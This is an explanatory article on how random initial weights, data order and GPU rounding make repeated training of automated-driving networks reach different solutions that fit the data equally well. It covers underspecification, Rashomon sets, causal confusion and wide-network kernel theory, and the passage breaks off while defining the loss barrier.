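# Multiple valid solutions and dependence on initial values in training neural networks for automated driving

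## What happens when a driving network is trained, and where does chance enter?

A neural network for automated driving is a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than by hand-written driving rules. It takes in data from the car's sensors and produces a steering angle, a braking command or a path for the car to follow. To train the network, developers set the weights to random numbers, then repeatedly compare its output with what a competent driver did and correct the weights slightly. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle from camera images.

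A developer can train the same network twice on the same recordings and get two different sets of weights, because the initial weights and several choices during training are random. Both networks may match the recordings about equally well and still drive differently.

### The training loop

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a network of about 250,000 weights that converted images from one front camera into steering commands. They collected about 72 hours of human driving, pairing each video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. Their network only steered, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a network with two outputs, steering and braking.

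Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights. For picture number $i$ the network puts out a steering value $\hat s_i$ and a braking value $\hat b_i$, and the recording holds the human's values $s_i$ and $b_i$. The loss is a single number for how far the network is from the human over all $N$ pictures:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\hat s_i-s_i)^2+(\hat b_i-b_i)^2\right]$$

Training lowers this number by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is a slope: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Each step moves every weight a little way downhill,

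$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation works out all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input.

Suppose a picture shows a lorry standing in the lane. The human driver braked at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network's output was 0.2. If raising one weight by a small amount raises the braking output by half that amount, the slope of the squared error for this weight is 2 × (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.5 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update adds 0.004 to the weight, and the braking output for that picture goes up slightly. The same step changes all the other weights, each according to its own slope.

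Computing the slopes over every picture at every step would take far too long, so developers use a small random batch each time. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used batches of 120 samples and a starting learning rate of 0.0002. Every 20,000 steps they tested the network on two hours of driving kept out of training, and they stopped when the error there kept rising. A training run is the whole process from the initial weights to the final ones. Its solution is the final weights and the behaviour they produce.

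### Where chance enters

The update formula is deterministic. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) points out that two runs with the same initial values and batches would produce identical networks if nothing else varied. Chance enters through the inputs developers give the formula and through the machine that computes it.

Chance enters before the first training step, when developers set the network's initial weights. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021), they usually draw each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how many inputs the layer has. The weights cannot all start at the same number, because identical units in a layer would receive identical updates and stay identical. Some developers start part of the network with weights learned in earlier training on other pictures. Codevilla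 and colleagues did this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so only the remaining weights were left to chance.

Chance also enters through the order of the training samples. Shuffling determines which images share a batch and which come early, and each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Codevilla and colleagues suspected that training for driving is especially sensitive to this order, because the samples are snapshots from longer drives and so violate the usual theory's assumption that samples are independent.

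Augmentation, which alters training samples to add variety, introduces more random draws. Bojarski and colleagues shifted and rotated their camera images by random amounts, so that the car appeared off-centre or askew in its lane, and set the steering label to bring it back within two seconds. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any few of them. Codevilla and colleagues applied it at a rate of 50% after the last image-processing layer.

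A seed can fix all four of these. Computers produce "random" numbers with a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is the same every time. Because the seed is only a label for that sequence, seeds 7 and 8 are no more alike than seeds 7 and 5,000, and no seed is good or bad in general. Fixing the seed selects the same solution each time training is repeated, but the other solutions that training could have reached still exist.

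One program may contain several random number generators. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used training library, a developer may have to seed PyTorch, the Python language and the numerical library NumPy separately. Separate seeds also let a researcher vary the initial values while keeping everything else the same. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses separate seeds for initial values, data order and augmentation, and fixing all three in that set-up gave the same network every time.

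Fixing the random seed does not remove the chance that comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of nearly every addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and most of it runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on auditable training, explains that a GPU may split one sum across thousands of lanes and combine the parts in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. For some GPU operations, the order also varies from run to run.

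The differences start out tiny but grow during training. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in a test of a single operation. In the experiments reported in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every other source of chance held fixed agreed exactly on a CPU, but on a GPU their weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

Developers can switch most of this off. Summers and Dinneen report that doing so reduces speed by about 15% with cuDNN, the GPU library they tested. PyTorch has a mode that uses deterministic operations where they exist and otherwise stops with an error. But PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or hardware platforms, even with identical seeds. *OPEN-1B* distinguishes determinism, which means the same result on the same machine and software, from bitwise reproducibility, which means the same result to the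 last digit on different machines too. A developer who reruns an old seed on a new GPU model should therefore expect a different training run, unless someone has engineered the system to prevent this. Such engineering is possible even at very large scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of the language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic end to end.

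### Kinds of driving system

The design of the driving software affects how much of a car's behaviour depends on one training run. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception detects objects and drivable road and estimates how fast other road users are moving. Prediction forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a safe and comfortable path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can inspect what passes between the modules and replace one without changing the others.

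An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensors to driving. The term has broadened, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes systems with recognisable internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction, provided that training tunes those stages towards the final plan. Chance also affects modular systems, because any module that is a neural network has its own initial values and shuffled data. An engineer who retrains a perception module can trace the effects by comparing the old and new lists of detected objects. With a network that goes straight from camera to steering, the obvious comparison is between how the old and new versions drive.

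Developers train end-to-end systems mainly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) identifies as the two most prominent approaches. The training loop above is an example of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions from the sensor data. The expert can also be a program. Codevilla and colleagues recorded one that had access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian in a simulator, and trained a network to match its controls from one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the recordings hardly show how to get back into lane, because the expert rarely drifts out of it. A network that makes small errors therefore soon reaches situations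 it had no training for. NVIDIA's augmentation used shifted pictures to address this problem.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, for instance points for progress and a deduction for a collision. Updates then make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Chance also affects the training data, because the network's own driving produces it. Two runs that begin with different weights therefore learn from different experience, whereas in behaviour cloning every run uses the same recordings.

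### Kinds of test

An open-loop test scores the network's plans against recorded data without letting it drive. A common source of this data is nuScenes, which holds 1,000 real street scenes, each about 20 seconds long and recorded by six cameras, according to *CLEAR* (2026). Open-loop tests require few resources and are easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues stress that they cannot measure how well the network recovers from its own mistakes. The next picture is always the one recorded by the human driver's car, however bad the network's plan was.

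In a closed-loop test, the network drives and its actions change what it sees next. Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with virtual towns, traffic and pedestrians. *BLUE* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as a set of 220 short CARLA routes that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. NAVSIM lies between open-loop and closed-loop tests. It simulates the network's plan on real recordings, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

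### Different networks, different test drives, different manoeuvres

Two drives through the same scene can differ for unrelated reasons, and papers do not always specify which of these a reported spread reflects.

One possible reason is that the networks differ because they came from different training runs. Seed variance is the spread of a result across runs that differ only in their random seed. Codevilla and colleagues estimated it by training the same model 12 times, and two of their networks that differed only in the seed drove in visibly different ways.

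Or the network is the same and the test came out differently. Pedestrians in CARLA may step into the road at random moments, and the version of the simulator that Codevilla and colleagues used, 0.8.4, did not repeat itself exactly, so they ran their benchmark comparisons three times and reported the mean and the spread. This is evaluation variance. Repeating the test drives gives a better estimate of how well one particular network drives. It gives no information at all about how the next training run would turn out, even if someone repeats the test a thousand times. (Open-loop scores hardly suffer from evaluation variance, since a recording does not change between tests, unless the planner itself picks among paths at random.)

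The remaining reason is that a traffic scene may allow several acceptable manoeuvres. A car can pass a parked van on the left or, on a wide one-way street, on the right. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a car turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go. Having several valid answers causes trouble even when training a single network. If half the recorded drivers steered around an obstacle at −1 (left) and half at +1 (right), the steering value with the lowest mean squared error is the average, 0, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute error instead. With an even split, that error is the same for every value from −1 to +1, so the data do not determine which of these values the network learns.

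Many recent planners therefore output several candidate paths, or a probability for each. PilotNet, the later version of NVIDIA's network, produced seven at once, including staying in lane, either half of a lane change and taking an exit, and a separate navigation system chose between them. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also reports a comparison of three networks started from different seeds. One set of weights produces all seven paths, while a PilotNet trained from another seed has different weights and produces its own version of all seven. If one network passes the van on the left and the other on the right, both may be driving well. If both pass on the left and one starts to brake too late, the late braking is still an error, even though the scene allows passing on either side.

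## Why can many different networks fit the same driving data?

Developers can learn little from a difference in weights alone between two training runs, because very different weights can compute exactly the same steering and braking for every picture a camera could deliver. A passenger would notice a difference only if the commands differed. Two sets of weights can also produce the same commands for all the recorded pictures but different commands for others, or one run can end with a clearly worse fit than another.

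### Different weights, same commands

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. In a ReLU unit, a very common kind, the function leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Suppose one unit in a layer responds to lorries and its neighbour responds to lane markings. A programmer who swaps the two, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gets a different list of weights and the same commands, because the next layer only adds up what arrives. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ such orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). For a layer of ten units that makes 3,628,800. ReLU units also allow rescaling. For any positive number $\alpha$,

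$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)=\frac{a}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha w x)$$

so a unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 does the same job as one with weights 4 and 1.5. Both turn an input of 1 into 6.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave the output the same in other kinds of components. Units that use the tanh function don't allow rescaling, but flipping the signs of their incoming and outgoing weights together has no effect on the output. In the attention layers of transformer networks, two of the weight matrices act only through their product, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. A network can also contain redundant units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) includes the case of a duplicated unit, which doesn't affect the output if the original and the copy each get half the outgoing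 weight.

A large distance between two networks' weights is therefore no evidence that they would drive a car differently. The developer has to compare their commands on the same inputs, and the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Zhao and colleagues distinguish weight changes that preserve the output on every possible input from those that preserve it only on a particular batch of data, and from those that preserve only the average loss over one distribution. A change that is harmless on the recordings may alter the commands on other inputs.

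### Runs that end with a worse fit

Training can also stop at weights that fit the data less well than other weights would. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden units on a small regression problem until the loss stopped falling, varying only the initial values (*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, 2025). The runs ended at several different losses. In 10% to 30% of them, two units had become copies of each other, so a smaller network could have computed the same function.

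Such traps seem to matter less in realistic networks. Almost all of them disappeared when Martinelli and colleagues gave each unit a bias, an adjustable constant that most networks include. Earlier theory that they cite also rules out inferior minima in extremely wide networks under general conditions. When a network does fit worse, its error on the recordings is larger, so the developer can discard the run and train again. This error can't distinguish between networks that fit equally well.

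### A braking command with two cues

Take a very small network that computes a braking command from two signals. The signal $x_1$ is high when the gap to the car ahead is closing, and $x_2$ is high when that car's brake lights are on:

$$\hat b = w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

In every recorded scene the two signals are equal, and the human's braking equals $x_1$. It therefore also equals $x_2$. Writing $m$ for the mean of $x_1^2$ over the recordings, the mean squared error comes to

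$$L(w_1,w_2)=m\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

The error is zero for every pair with $w_1+w_2=1$, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. Gradient descent follows the slopes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=2m\,(w_1+w_2-1)$$

The slopes are identical, so each step adds the same amount to both weights and leaves their difference, $w_1-w_2$, unchanged. With a suitably small learning rate, their sum approaches 1. For example, with $m=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, weights that start at (0.8, −0.2) move to (0.88, −0.12), then to (0.928, −0.072), and so on towards (1, 0). Weights that start with difference $\delta$ always end at $\left(\tfrac{1+\delta}{2},\tfrac{1-\delta}{2}\right)$.

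| Initial $(w_1,w_2)$ | Final $(w_1,w_2)$ | Error on the recordings | Command: gap closing, brake lights dead | Command: brake lights on, gap steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A held-out test would not distinguish these networks if its scenes came from the same drives, because the two signals agree there too. If the brake lights on the car ahead fail while the gap is closing, one network brakes at half strength, another brakes fully, and the network that started at (−0.2, 0.8) does not brake.

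In the braking problem, the result of training depends on the initial values even though the loss has only one valley. The loss is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, and every minimum of a convex function is equally low. The surface is a trough with a flat floor along the line $w_1+w_2=1$. Gradient descent goes straight down the side of the trough and stops at the floor, so where it stops depends on where it began. In other problems, training can also end in whichever of several valleys is nearest, which adds to this dependence and is how people often explain it.

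The same effect occurs in nonlinear models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated infections from the early weeks of an outbreak. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$, but early infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a period of 10 days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. In the standard model, about 30% of the population are infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the initial value of $D$ in training, the forecasts varied widely. The model gave wrong forecasts even though they had generated the data from it.

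### More weights than the data constrain

Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the braking network's commands on the recordings. This is the only such direction for its two weights, but larger linear models can have many. If a direction $v$ in the space of weights satisfies $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every recorded input $x_i$, then moving the weights along $v$ doesn't change the model's command for any recorded input. The gradient is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs, so it has no component along $v$, and training leaves the initial weights' component along $v$ unchanged. With $d$ weights and $N$ recorded inputs, there are at least $d-N$ independent directions of this kind.

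Many different networks can fit the same data even when there are many recordings, because how well the data constrain the weights depends on how many independent ways the inputs vary. A million braking scenes with $x_1=x_2$ constrain the two weights no better than one scene does. Even at one picture a second, NVIDIA's training drives yield slightly more pictures than its steering network had weights, but this does not show that the data determine the weights, since successive pictures from a motorway vary little.

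For a deep network, the same reasoning holds near any set of weights that fits the data. If the network gives one output per picture, small changes to the weights can alter its outputs on $N$ pictures in at most $N$ independent ways. When the network has more than $N$ weights, some combinations of weights can therefore change without altering, to a first approximation, any of the outputs on the recorded pictures. Some of these changes are harmless, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, but others alter the commands for pictures outside the recordings.

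D'Amour and colleagues analyzed one such case mathematically. They took a network with one hidden layer, fixed the weights into that layer at random values and trained only the weights out of it. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random values have the same error on data like the training data. Yet for either network, there is a small, constant shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. D'Amour and colleagues chose each shift to harm one particular network, so their result proves that weaknesses specific to one network exist, but not how often they would matter in real traffic.

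### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

A solution is valid if it meets the developer's criterion on the training and test data, such as an error below some limit. A valid solution can still be unsafe. In the braking example, the weights (0, 1) are valid, but a car using them would drive into another car whose brake lights had failed. Underspecification means that the data and the training procedure allow several valid solutions that behave differently outside that data.

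D'Amour and colleagues give a formal version. Let $P$ be the distribution of situations from which the training data come, and let $\ell$ measure the error on a single case. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected error,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

A pipeline consists of the data, the network design, the training procedure and the checks. It is underspecified if it could return any of a set $\mathcal{F}^*$ of many predictors with similar risk. This is a problem when members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on situations drawn from a distribution other than $P$. The pipeline does not distinguish between them, so its choice is arbitrary, even if one of them relies on the right cue.

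A related idea is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all models of a given kind whose error lies within a stated tolerance of a reference model's error. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the models of that kind, $L$ for the loss, $f_R$ for the reference model and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance, the definition in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) reads

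$$\mathcal{R}_{L,\epsilon}(f_R)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f)]\le \mathbb{E}[L(f_R)]+\epsilon\}$$

In practice, developers replace the expected loss with the average over a dataset. The reference is typically the model that fits the sample best in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), while *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) fixes it in advance, independently of the sample. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, drop the reference and cap the loss at $\epsilon$. They also describe an early experiment by the statistician Leo Breiman, who retrained a small neural network 100 times from different initial values and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

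For the braking network with $m=1$, a perfect reference and a tolerance of 0.01, the Rashomon set is the infinitely long strip where $w_1+w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The strip includes (5, −4), which gradient descent from small initial values would never reach, so a Rashomon set can be far larger than the set of networks that training produces. The definition also doesn't depend on what the models do outside the data. A Rashomon set can be large because it contains rescaled copies of a single function, which would be no problem for a car.

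The set of valid networks shrinks when the developer adds requirements. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, proposes a definition with several measures, in which two models belong to the same set only if they perform similarly on every measure. For example, a driving team could require similar steering error, braking error and collision rate. Two networks with the same steering error might then fall into different sets because one collides more often.

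### Counting the ways to fit the data

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, put the behaviour outside the data into the definition itself. They consider networks that answer yes or no. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the networks of one design. Within it, take the largest subset $\mathcal{H}'$ whose members have an error below $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ on the training data and below $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$ on held-out data of the same kind, while any two members give different answers with probability close to 1 on data from outside that distribution. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of volumes

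$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

The requirement that networks disagree is too strict if taken literally. On a yes-or-no question, a third network must agree with at least one of two others, so at most two networks can disagree with each other almost everywhere. The ratio is better read as an ideal. In practice, Teney and colleagues count how many networks they can train that all fit the data while relying on different features.

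The method trains several networks together and penalises similarity between their input gradients. A network's input gradient lists how strongly its output responds to each part of a given input. The penalty for a pair of networks is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. In the braking example, the input gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so the networks (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no penalty, while (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have a penalty of 0.5. With only two signals, at most two networks can have gradients that are all perpendicular to each other.

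A network trained on pictures can satisfy the penalty by responding to changes in isolated pixels that never occur in real photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore also penalise gradients that point away from the kinds of variation found in natural pictures. They say that without such a limit, virtually every model would count as severely underspecified.

Their clearest experiment used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four images indicated the correct answer, so a network could rely on any of them. Each of four tests kept a different image informative and randomised the other three. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was informative and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the other tests. With the two penalties and some fine-tuning, the best of eight networks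 for each test scored 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles, close to the scores of networks trained directly for those tests. Achieving these scores requires knowing in advance which network to pick for each test.

Changing only the initial values had not revealed the alternatives, because handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart that ordinary training relied on them and ignored the other images. Teney and colleagues saw something similar on microscope slides of tissue from several hospitals, where they kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Its accuracy on slides from new hospitals was 68.4%, with a spread of only 0.1 points over six seeds, but their method found classifiers on the same features that reached about 82%. So when several training runs agree, the data may still be underspecified, because the runs may all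 have relied on the easiest cue.

Teney and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot rely on the usual held-out data to choose the network that will do best elsewhere, unless further assumptions hold. Other researchers have suggested that networks that do better on the usual held-out data also tend to do better elsewhere, and Teney and colleagues accept that this may work as a rule of thumb. The rule fails completely in the braking example, where all the networks score equally on the held-out data.

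### Why driving data leave so much open

Cues in traffic occur together for physical reasons. When a car brakes, its lights come on, the gap closes, the traffic behind it slows, and there is often a junction ahead. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) treats the problem as finding which inputs cause the expert's action. If a scene has $n$ separate factors, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible answers, or over a million for 20 factors. Recordings eliminate some of these answers, but only where the factors varied separately during recording.

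The car's own motion is an especially convenient cue, since a car going straight usually keeps going straight for the next moment. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that a planner can score well in open-loop tests by extrapolating that motion alone. The same cue underlies the inertia problem, in which a network that has stopped the car fails to start it again.

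Scenes in which the cues differ are rare, and a few of them may not be enough. Suppose the developer adds some scenes to the braking data in which the gap closes, the brake lights are dead and the human brakes fully. Only (1, 0) now fits all the data, so with enough training the initial values should stop mattering. How long this takes depends on how common the added scenes are. If they make up one in a thousand, every active signal is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the error in the sum of the weights falls by about 40% per step, while the remaining error in their difference takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If the developer stops training before then, the weights keep much of their starting difference. The network at (0, 1), which gives the closing gap no weight, has a mean squared error of only 0.001 on the enlarged data, so a Rashomon set with that tolerance still includes it.

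More ordinary driving data doesn't help narrow down the networks that fit. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) suggests that large datasets, despite their size and geographic spread, may mostly capture scenes that current models already handle. It gives examples of a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, making reasoning errors on data from northern Europe and India.

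The recordings also contain the camera images and the driver's pedal use, but not the hazard that made the driver act. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, the camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. A network can get a low training error by braking whenever the indicator is on. On the road, it then fails to start braking because the indicator stays off until the brakes are applied. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the lit indicator. The problem gets worse when the driver can see something that the network's sensors miss, because the true reason for the action is then absent from the network's input.

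Sometimes the misleading cue fits the data better than the right one. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for networks that learned to drive in a realistic video game, with or without the car's past positions as an extra input. The networks with this history predicted held-out expert actions better, but they averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 for the others, though with a wide spread. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural and distinguish it from underspecification. If the wrong cue lowers the error, training will tend to find it from any initial values, so retraining with new seeds is likely to reproduce the defect. If the right and wrong cues fit equally well, as in the braking example, the seed can determine which one the network learns.

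As de Haan and colleagues point out, someone could find out which cue the driver uses by switching the dashboard indicator on and off by hand and watching whether the driver brakes, but logs of ordinary driving contain no such experiments.

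## How do the initial values decide which solution training reaches?

The effect of the initial values can be calculated exactly for networks with extremely wide hidden layers, trained with a small learning rate and squared-error loss. A short formula gives the trained network's output for any picture, and it includes the untrained network's outputs. Networks of practical size follow this formula only loosely. In experiments with them, a tiny change to a single initial weight led training to a different solution.

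### A formula for very wide networks

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the steering command for picture $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$, and let $f_0(x)$ be the command of the untrained network, whose weights are $\theta_0$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its initial weights:

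$$f(x,\theta)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how fast the command for $x$ changes as each weight changes. A very wide network has so many weights that each one needs to move only slightly for the commands to change a lot, so the approximation stays accurate throughout training. Once the loss has stopped falling, the command for any picture is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr)$$

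$X$ stands for all the recorded pictures and $y$ for the human's commands, so $y-f_0(X)$ lists the untrained network's errors on the recordings. The kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x')$ measures how similarly the network treats two pictures. A training step that raises the command for $x'$ also raises the command for $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. $K(x,X)$ is the row of similarities between the new picture and each recorded one, and $K(X,X)$ is the table of similarities among the recorded pictures. Multiplying by the inverse of $K(X,X)$ prevents double counting, so a hundred nearly identical motorway pictures don't change the command a hundred times as much as one would.

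With a single recorded picture $x_1$, the kernel terms reduce to the ratio $r=K(x,x_1)/K(x_1,x_1)$. Suppose the human steered 0.6 to the right in that picture, and two networks start with different random weights. The untrained outputs below are made up, and the formula gives the trained ones.

| Picture | $r$ | Network A, untrained | Network A, trained | Network B, untrained | Network B, trained |
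|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded picture | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| A partly similar picture | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| An unrelated picture | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both networks fit the recording perfectly. On the unrelated picture, A steers right and B steers left, exactly as they did before training. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y+\Bigl[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Bigr]$$

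In the limit of infinite width the kernel no longer depends on the random draw, so the part before the bracket is the same for every seed. The bracket contains everything that remains of the initial values. It is zero for every recorded picture, and for a picture with no similarity to any recording it equals $f_0(x)$ in full. (The two-weight braking network is already linear, so for that network the formula is exact.)

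The remainder follows a known distribution. The output of an untrained wide network is a sum of many random contributions, so over many seeds it follows a bell curve, and so does the output after training. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026), drawing on earlier theory, describes this as the distribution of an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks with independent initial values. Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 samples. For inputs between two training samples, the mean and spread of the outputs matched the theory well throughout training. But they also show that this spread is not the uncertainty Bayesian statistics would assign given the data, so a developer shouldn't read it as the probability that a command is wrong.

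If training stops early, some of $f_0$ can remain even on the recordings. The error there shrinks as $e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}$, where $t$ is the training time, at a different speed for each pattern in the data. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), gradient descent first learns the patterns on which the kernel acts most strongly, which are those with the largest eigenvalues. The initial error lasts longest in patterns with small eigenvalues.

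In the infinite-width limit, the trained network depends on its initial values only through its untrained outputs, $f_0(x)$. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) confirms this by subtracting $f_0(x)$ from the network's output before and during training, so that every network initially outputs zero for every input. The trained result is then the same for every random draw, but the method requires storing a second copy of the weights. In the paper's experiments, narrow networks still deviated noticeably from the theoretical solution, and the gap narrowed as the width grew.

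### Why practical networks depart from it

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the kernel theory, which include infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate, a squared-error loss and weights that hardly move from their initial values. Theorists call training "lazy" when it meets the last condition.

The proofs require extremely wide networks. For one such theorem, *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) calculates a width of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ hidden units even on small test problems. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the usual guarantees need a width well above the number of training samples, and that this requirement grows steeply with depth. A driving network trained on a million pictures would need far more than a million units in each hidden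 layer. The proofs need these widths, but a narrower network may still follow the formula.

Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 1,024 channels per layer, the network behaved much like its straight-line approximation. The mismatch between the two grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with the network's width. They accept that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime.

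A more basic objection is that lazy training leaves out feature learning. The kernel stays fixed, so the network uses only the features that its random initial weights provide. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes such a network as effectively a fixed feature extractor. A practical network changes its features during training, for instance by developing units that respond to brake lights, and this changes which pictures it treats as similar. Two training runs can then end with different features, which the formula cannot represent.

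The formula also implies that the trained network depends only mildly on its initial values. The bracket is linear in $f_0$, so halving the difference between two untrained networks halves the difference between the trained ones. If this held in practice, two runs with almost identical initial weights would produce networks that drive almost identically.

### Perturbing one of two copies

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, made two copies, added a small random change to the weights of one, and trained both to the end. The copies received the same batches in the same order with the same augmentation, and the computations were deterministic. When they ran the procedure without the change, the two networks ended up exactly the same, so any difference in the main experiment came from the change.

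Most experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues applied perturbations of 0.01% to 10% of the overall size of the initial weights at the start, at several points early in training and as late as halfway through. Some perturbations pointed in random directions. Others imitated one extra training step on a random batch, the kind of difference a new data order would introduce. Kwok and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds.

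They then compared the two final networks in four ways:

- the distance between the two lists of weights;
- the loss barrier between them;
- the same barrier after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other's;
- the similarity of the signals in their last block of layers on the same 1,000 images, expressed as an angle from 0 (the same) to 90 degrees (unrelated).

The loss barrier tells whether two solutions lie in the same valley of the loss. Take the straight line between their weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and compare the loss along the way with the value expected from interpolating between the two ends. The barrier is the largest excess:

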